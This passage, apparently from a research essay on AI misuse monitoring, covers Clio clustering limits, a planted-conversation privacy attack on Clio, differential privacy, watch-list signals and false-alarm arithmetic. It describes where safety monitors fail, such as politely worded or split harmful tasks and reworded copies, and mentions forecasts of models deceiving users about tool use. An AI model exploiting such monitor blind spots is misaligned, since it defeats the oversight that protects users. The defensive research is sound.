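| Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics | Too many flags | Often treated descriptions of weapons and damage as harmful |

The 31 percent figure does not mean that the classifiers missed violations in the other 69 percent, because some of the role-play may have been acceptable. Claude may also have refused some of the requests. Still, a provider that measured only its classifiers' overall error rate would not have learned that they had particular trouble with translation.

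One weakness of the comparison is that it treats Claude's concern scores as the correct answer. The scores ranked harm much as people did in a check on 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84), but Claude and a classifier can both miss the same thing. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that monitoring programs rely heavily on how bluntly someone words a request, as does the model when deciding whether to refuse. All the monitors in the study were therefore weakest on the harmful requests that the model would answer. A politely worded new misuse could get both a low concern score and few flags, and so would not show up as a disagreement between Claude and the classifier.

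### Uses too rare to form a cluster

Whether a use forms a cluster depends largely on its base rate, the share of conversations in which it occurs. Suppose a provider samples one million conversations and sets k so that the average cluster contains 100 conversations, the size Tamkin and colleagues assumed in their cost estimate.

| Base rate of the use | Expected conversations in the sample | Likely result |
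|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | One or more clusters of its own |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Perhaps one cluster |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Usually part of a larger cluster about something else |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Vanishes into another cluster, or is missing from the sample altogether |

A use that appears in 100 conversations may get its own cluster if the requests resemble one another and few others. If people describe the task in many different ways, k-means may scatter the requests across clusters. A use that occurs once in a million conversations has about a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of a million. If it is in the sample, k-means will assign it to a cluster whose name describes the other conversations in it. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

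A larger sample is only a partial solution. To get about 100 examples of the rarest use in the table, the provider would need 100 million conversations, which would cost about $49,000 at the 2024 rate. A large company could easily afford that, but if clusters stayed the same size, there would be a million of them, and someone would have to pick out the important one.

Filtering the conversations first is more practical. Before the elections, Claude selected conversations related to American politics, and Clio clustered only those. If a filter keeps 1 percent of all conversations and every instance of the rare use, that use becomes a hundred times more common in the filtered data, rising from one in a million conversations to one in 10,000.

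Filtering conversations by subject requires some idea of what to look for, whereas a provider can filter by product or date without one. Anthropic could select the conversations in which Claude operated a computer without knowing what people might do with the feature. PLACE, the prediction that new misuse appears where users can combine the most, would suggest filtering by product, and TIMING, the prediction that it appears soon after a change, would suggest filtering by date. To find a rare use that could do great harm, the provider needs a system that checks every conversation, despite the false alarms this brings.

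### What the conversations leave out

Even a complete set of conversations would not establish what people intended. Someone can misstate their purpose or divide a project among several companies' models, so that each provider has only a harmless part. Newer methods can combine the parts that one provider has. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested an approach from Anthropic in which a model summarizes each interaction, then uses the summaries to report on the overall pattern. This improved detection of harmful computer use, with a larger improvement when the newer of two Claude models was the monitor.

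It is also hard to tell from a conversation what happened afterwards. A request for search keywords does not show whether anyone published the spam. Coding agents leave better records, because the software logs what they do. In a 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared a classifier's labels with these logs and found that code had changed in more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying it. The logs can confirm that the agent changed the code, but the harm may come later, when somebody runs the program.

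Some customers are missing from the data. The published Clio results covered only users of Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. Anthropic's safety investigations also included some API traffic, but excluded trusted organizations whose contracts forbid the company to keep their data. An organized group that obtained such a contract, or broke into the account of a customer that had one, would not appear in the data.

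Providers were trying to narrow this gap in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic began requiring business customers who used Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. For organizations that cannot accept this, Anthropic announced an option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, to be phased in from the fall.

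OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) previews a different arrangement. It says that the company's existing checks for zero-data-retention customers examined each interaction separately. The new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer controls the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. The system could reveal a known kind of misuse spread over many requests, but it seems poorly suited to finding an unlisted one, which may have no category and which staff cannot notice without reading the conversations or a description of them.

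Providers can't use these methods on a model that someone runs on their own computer. After the surveillance system in Mali moved to locally installed models, no provider had any of its conversations to cluster.

### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers, so searching their conversations for unlisted uses can itself violate their privacy. In the research version of Clio, Claude leaves identifying details out of each summary and cluster description. The software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10 percent of the originals, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

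These protections depend on Claude following instructions, and nobody can prove that it always will. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an outsider who planted conversations in the data could get the system to reveal private medical facts from somebody else's chat. The automatic privacy check did not reliably catch the leaks. The target chats were synthetic, and the attacker already knew a few things about the person.

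Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its live system, because the attacker would not know when the company was sampling and the random sample would have to include the planted conversations. The company also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified nobody. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not rule out their attack. They argue that as more outside researchers get access, more people will know a study's design and have a reason to plant conversations. The experiment shows that the layers can fail together, but not that this has happened to any real user.

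Researchers at Google have tried to replace these protections with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one conversation. A program M satisfies the guarantee if, for every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the published result would have been almost as likely without any particular conversation. With ε at 0.1, including a conversation can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11 percent, plus δ. This limit holds no matter how well the language model follows instructions. Someone with hundreds of conversations gets weaker protection unless the calculation treats them as a unit.

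*Urania*, by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), presents the first system of Clio's kind with such a guarantee. The system adds random noise when it forms clusters and counts keywords, and it writes each cluster's description only from the keywords. Google Research's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* reports that stricter privacy settings produced fewer and less precise clusters, which covered fewer topics.

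*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) finds topics from keywords instead of using embeddings and k-means. A language model extracts a summary and a few keywords from each conversation. The system counts how many conversations contain each keyword, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. The model then proposes topics from these keywords and sorts the summaries into them. Under strict privacy settings, the topics were better than Urania's.

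However, the threshold removes many of the words that would help a provider find unlisted uses, because words that appear in only a few conversations are the most likely both to identify someone and to belong to a new use. At the strictest setting, no keywords may remain, and the model then proposes topics from its general knowledge. These topics may still look sensible, but the model could have listed them without the conversation data.

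Calliope's private version also cannot show which conversations belong to which topic, so staff could not use it to find the accounts behind a suspicious topic. Anthropic avoids this problem in its safety work by switching off some of Clio's protections and limiting who can see the results. Users then have to trust the company's internal rules, because the tests of the research version do not apply to the version used for safety work.

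### What forums and user reports add

Public sources cover some of what conversation data leaves out. People on forums discuss models they run at home and sometimes say what they want them for, as the 4chan users who traded tools for making fake nude images did. A victim can report harm that happened after the conversation ended. One report may also be enough to reveal an unlisted use, whereas a cluster needs dozens of similar conversations. The streamer BrookeAB complained about Grok six months before the number of sexualized images surged.

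Public reports can also reveal failures that automatic filters miss. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected problematic interactions with AI applications from publicly reported incidents, then tested whether existing filters would have prevented them. They found a significant gap in the filters' protection. Misinformation was the most common hazard in their collection, but that may partly reflect what people notice and choose to publicize. Victims who don't know that a model was involved can't report its involvement, and people who profit from a method of misuse have good reason to keep it off public forums.

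A report also gives the provider something specific to search for. Suppose a user forwards a prompt that is circulating on a forum. Staff can search all the traffic they are allowed to examine for similar requests, including requests too rare to form a cluster, and count the accounts involved. They may find only three accounts, or a use that had been common for months under an uninformative cluster name.

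## Choosing what to monitor and checking that it worked

A forwarded prompt gives a provider something exact to search for, but providers can't count on receiving one. The predictions that matched recorded misuse can suggest broader patterns to look for. COPYING has the most support. TIMING and DISPLACEMENT have some, as does the part of MOTIVE about misuse that looks permitted in any single conversation. PEOPLE is supported only for setups that take effort to make. PLACE failed for fake nude images, and nobody has tested it fairly elsewhere, so a provider should test it at a launch before assigning staff based on it.

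### The watch list

No CSCW study proposed the signals in this table. They are inferences from how the predictions fared.

| Prediction | Signal | Data it needs | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPYING | Near-identical prompts, saved instructions or skill files in accounts with no known connection | The text, or a numerical fingerprint of it, for several weeks | Published templates, coursework, a company's standard instructions |
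| MOTIVE | Many accounts that share payment details or timing and work on one narrow task | Payment and login records, linked to conversations | Offices that share a login, businesses that automate a single task |
| TIMING | A use whose base rate jumps soon after a launch or a new safeguard | Daily counts for each product, including earlier launches | Curiosity, press coverage, examination season |
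| DISPLACEMENT | Reworded versions of refused requests, or a removed setup that reappears in a new account | A record of refusals and removals | People rewording a harmless request that the model refused by mistake |
| PEOPLE | One author's setup behind many suspicious conversations | Publication and installation records | Popular authors whose work somebody else misuses |

The signals for COPYING and MOTIVE appeared together in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Chinese AI companies were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and reason transparently from real data, which many honest customers might also ask for. But variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests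 in a synchronized pattern. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize because it used several types of account.

The same investigation adds some support for TIMING, which had seemed a poor fit for organized groups. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But MiniMax was already misusing Claude, so a provider that watched only for new accounts after the launch would have missed the change.

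For DISPLACEMENT, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends a similar signal, a series of near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied. It also recommends watching for sudden changes of purpose within a session, such as a move from harmless questions to running code or reading sensitive data. An agent's ordinary users also make that move whenever they go from asking about a task to telling the agent to do it.

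### How developers monitor misuse in 2026

Nearly all frontier AI systems now have some form of monitoring, though its rigor varies, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August, groups monitoring with access control as deployment measures, which developers use in addition to measures taken during training and pre-release testing.

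Anthropic's investigators get leads from automated detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they then examine the activity, try to work out who is behind it, ban the accounts and use the findings to improve the company's classifiers and policies. The company also takes reports from users for services covered by the European Union's Digital Services Act, as its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains.

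OpenAI works in much the same way. Its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations which "would not be clear from any single moment". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that human reviewers read conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt other people, and can report an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company revises its evaluations as new patterns of misuse appear.

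Both companies therefore already look beyond single conversations, and they may well use some of the signals in the table. The watch list adds a reason to search for these patterns before anyone knows what the misuse is. Its signals are best used at the detection stage, to pick out groups of conversations for an investigator to read. They are poor grounds for an automatic ban because each has innocent explanations.

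The signals differ in how long the provider has to keep data. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its Fable models for 30 days, which might be enough to find copied setups. Comparing one launch with the last requires data from a much longer period, but only daily counts, which a provider can keep after deleting the text.

Some good signals of misuse come from past cases rather than from appropriation theory. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts. The 54 that had used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other technique was as good a marker of high risk. Anthropic has since extended its detectors to cover the techniques associated with high scores. A watch list based on appropriation theory is useful only if it finds misuse that signals like this one miss.

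A single provider rarely sees a whole operation because, as OpenAI noted in February 2026, threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that the company began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The group ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams, and OpenAI notes that such networks rarely keep to one type. A detector trained on romance scams could lose track of a group like this when it switches to another type of scam, but a signal based on the group's accounts or reused instructions might still find it.

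An alarm also has to come in time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, so its value depends on whether somebody acts on the signal. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of AI agents, including some in which a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. They gave credit only if the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task. By the usual measures, the better monitors separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones very well, but all of them were poor at raising the alarm within that period.

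### The arithmetic of false alarms

Because misuse is rare, a detector can classify almost every conversation correctly and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1,000 of a provider's 10 million conversations are misuse, a base rate of 0.01 percent. A content detector, which classifies each conversation by its text, catches 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. A copy signal, which flags near-identical setups across accounts, catches only 60 percent of the misuse but wrongly flags just 0.01 percent of everything else. These figures are all illustrative, as is the assumed review time of five minutes per conversation.

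| | Content detector | Copy signal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse caught | 900 | 600 |
| False alarms | 99,990 | About 1,000 |
| Conversations flagged | 100,890 | About 1,600 |
| Share of flagged conversations that are misuse | 0.9% | 37.5% |
| Time to review them all | About 8,400 hours | About 133 hours |

The share of flagged conversations that are misuse is called precision. If b is the base rate, r the share of misuse that the detector catches and f the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags, then

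precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

When b is tiny, lowering f improves precision far more than raising r does. Raising the content detector's catch rate from 90 to 100 percent would hardly change its precision, while cutting its false alarms to a tenth would raise precision almost tenfold.

The copy signal misses 400 of the 1,000 cases. These would include requests written from scratch, such as those from a lone person seeking help with a weapon, and requests from groups that have a model reword each copy. Many accounts pushing the same content once revealed spam campaigns, but *TeleTwin* (2026), which concerns the detection of influence operations, warns that language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid. Comparing meanings instead of words would recover some of these cases but raise more false alarms. The signal also misses all activity on downloaded models.

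Reviewing only the conversations that both methods flag would miss much of the misuse that the copy signal is meant to catch. The copy signal is on the watch list because some misuse looks permitted in any single conversation, and the content detector is likely to miss those cases. Requiring both flags would leave about 540 cases of misuse and only ten false alarms, but that estimate assumes the two methods' errors are unrelated.

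The copy signal's false alarms also come in batches. If a popular teacher publishes a homework prompt and it appears in 5,000 conversations, false alarms rise from 1,000 to 6,000 and precision falls from 37.5 percent to about 9. But a reviewer who recognizes the prompt can dismiss all 5,000 at once. For this signal, the number of different setups predicts the workload better than the number of conversations does.

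Real detectors have a similar problem. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, used 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations to test a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms. The software company ImproveIT Solutions commissioned and paid for the study as an independent assessment of the service. For social engineering (attempts to trick people into giving up money or access), the service caught 92.5 percent of the harmful English cases and wrongly flagged 4.3 percent of the harmless ones. By a cautious estimate, half of its flags would be correct if one message in ten were harmful, but only 8 percent would be if one in a hundred were. At the base rate in the example above, the measured rates imply that about 0.2 percent of flags would be correct.

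For three of the six harms, the service wrongly flagged none of the harmless English cases. But there were only about 115 such cases for each harm, so the true rate could be as high as 3.2 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that false alarms occur in no more than 0.01 percent of conversations, a provider would need about 30,000 harmless conversations from its own traffic with no false alarms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reports that monitors set to flag 1 percent of one public collection of chats flagged between 2.0 and 3.6 percent of another. At 3.6 percent, the content detector in the example would flag more than 360,000 conversations.

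Benchmarks can hide the problem because their designers include plenty of misuse. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid measures that depend on how common misuse is, and report how much misuse a monitor catches while wrongly flagging less than 10 percent of harmless transcripts. This is a fair way to compare monitors, but that limit is too loose for a provider with 10 million conversations, since it would allow almost a million false alarms.

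### What to do about a newly found use

Once reviewers confirm that a new use is real, the provider can permit it, build a supported version of it, restrict it or remove the accounts. The right choice depends on how much harm the use does and what its users would do next.

Permitting a use makes sense when it does little harm, and it keeps the use where the provider can see it. Employers have faced the same choice with staff who use AI tools without approval. Some of the organizations in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) blocked public chatbots soon after ChatGPT came out, but more of them chose to monitor. One participant preferred "to monitor, to understand, to educate, and respond". The organizations also learned from monitoring which tools their staff wanted. Permitting a use takes nothing away from legitimate users and gives nobody a reason to move elsewhere, but the use may harm people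 before the provider changes its mind.

A supported version makes sense when a use is valuable to some people but dangerous in the hands of others. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets people who defend computer systems do work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict, and OpenAI reserves its models' most sensitive cyber and biological abilities for "trusted defenders". In two of the biology cases in its September report, Anthropic found researchers redesigning toxins in ways that could lead to medicines or weapons. Its classifier let most of the work through by design, because it was built to keep novices from information about known biological weapons, and these compounds were new. Since no classifier can reliably detect such researchers' intent, the company concluded that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

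Such programmes require legitimate users to prove that they are legitimate, and students and independent researchers may have no institution to vouch for them. A good record can also mislead. One extortionist in the same report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies that he had also broken into. In principle, a supported version should reduce displacement by giving honest users a reason to stay, but neither company has published figures showing whether it does.

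Restricting a use means blocking particular requests or weakening the answers to them, while leaving the account open. Anthropic's Fable model passes cybersecurity questions that trigger its safeguards to a less capable model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. A wrongly flagged user then gets a worse answer instead of losing the account. Some restrictions affect everyone. Claude now summarizes its reasoning to make stolen transcripts less useful for training, so honest developers can't read the original reasoning either. Some users respond to a restriction by switching models, as Zhipu's staff did when they turned from Fable to an older Claude model whose safeguards they judged weaker. A provider that restricts its newest model should therefore check its older ones for the same use.

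Removing accounts is the obvious response to fraud, but it also does the most harm when the provider is wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, along with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 overturned decisions. About 3 percent of appeals succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistaken may differ, because most people never appealed and the company judged the appeals itself. Even if only one ban in a thousand was a mistake, about 1,450 accounts were wrongly banned.

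Determined groups expect some of their accounts to be banned. The proxy services that resell Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it replace each banned account with a new one, and one service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That service mixed requests from companies copying Claude with those from unrelated customers, so removing its accounts would have cut off both. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organization behind them and act against all of that organization's accounts together. It can also require users to verify their identity. Identity checks should make banned accounts slower to replace, but they also burden honest users who resemble resellers.

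People may move a blocked setup to new accounts or to the provider's other products, so a fall in the original use does not show that they have stopped. Whichever response a provider chooses, it could measure this displacement by counting how often similar setups appear in those places over the next few weeks.

### A test before launch

A watch list will always seem to work if the people who wrote it also decide afterwards what counts as a success. A fairer test would begin before a product launch:

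1. Staff write down the tailoring options in which they expect new misuse to appear, along with the share of traffic that each option carries.
2. They define a new misuse cluster. For example, it might need at least 20 conversations, from at least five accounts, that break the usage policy in a way missing from the company's dated list of known misuse.
3. They freeze the list and the definitions.
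4. For 90 days after the launch, the provider searches all its products equally hard.
5. Reviewers who have not seen the list decide which clusters are new and where each one arose.

Suppose they find 20 new clusters, and 12 of them fall in options that the list named, which together carry 15 percent of traffic. About three would fall there by chance, so the list captured four times as many as expected. If the clusters were independent, a result at least this good would occur by chance only about once in 200,000 attempts.

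The clusters may not be independent, however. If one group was behind nine of the 12, the provider found four separate cases in the listed options and eight elsewhere, and the list did only about twice as well as chance. Traffic is also an easy standard to beat. Anyone who knew that half of last quarter's misuse came from the same options would have expected ten of the 20 clusters there. If that rate continued, 12 or more would turn up there about one time in four. Searching all options equally hard also matters, because staff who search the listed options hardest will find the most misuse there, and the list will look accurate whether or not it is.

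The obvious alternative is to draw up the list through capability-based threat modelling. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks in which certain levels of capability trigger stronger controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Google DeepMind's approach, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to check whether a model can cause severe harm and to introduce mitigations only if it can. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control over AI, while the company's method for harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. A list drawn only from these frameworks would omit the fake dating apps and most of the GPT-3 uses that surprised OpenAI, although companies have other policies for such harms.

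The two lists are hard to compare because a capability list names harms and an appropriation list names places and times. One solution is to have two teams, one for each list, work separately and choose any combination of subjects, products and dates that covers no more than 15 percent of traffic. The provider would then count how many of the 20 new clusters fell within each selection, and rate their severity on a scale fixed in advance. A count alone would favor an appropriation list that caught 12 clusters over a capability list that caught five, even if the only cluster that could have killed anybody was among the five.

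No provider appears to have published a test of this kind. There are forecasts of how many AI incidents will occur, such as the one in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), which projects trends from an OECD database. But a count of incidents does not show where a new kind of misuse will appear.

The closest published work, from OpenAI, concerns the behaviour of models, not users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they finalised forecasts for 20 categories, including sexual content and deceiving users about the use of tools,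 before looking at the results from real traffic.

When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 percent of the time. But they did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation differed from the real product. The method also reuses what people typed to an earlier model, so it can't forecast uses that people invent after the launch.

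Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than from one deployment to the next. If misuse rates fluctuate as much, a provider could easily mistake an ordinary rise for the effect of a launch, and would need records from several months without a launch to tell the two apart. The study also found that, even with data from about 1.3 million conversations, it was hard to make better predictions than by assuming rates would stay the same as in the previous deployment. A watch list should therefore have to outperform that assumption too.
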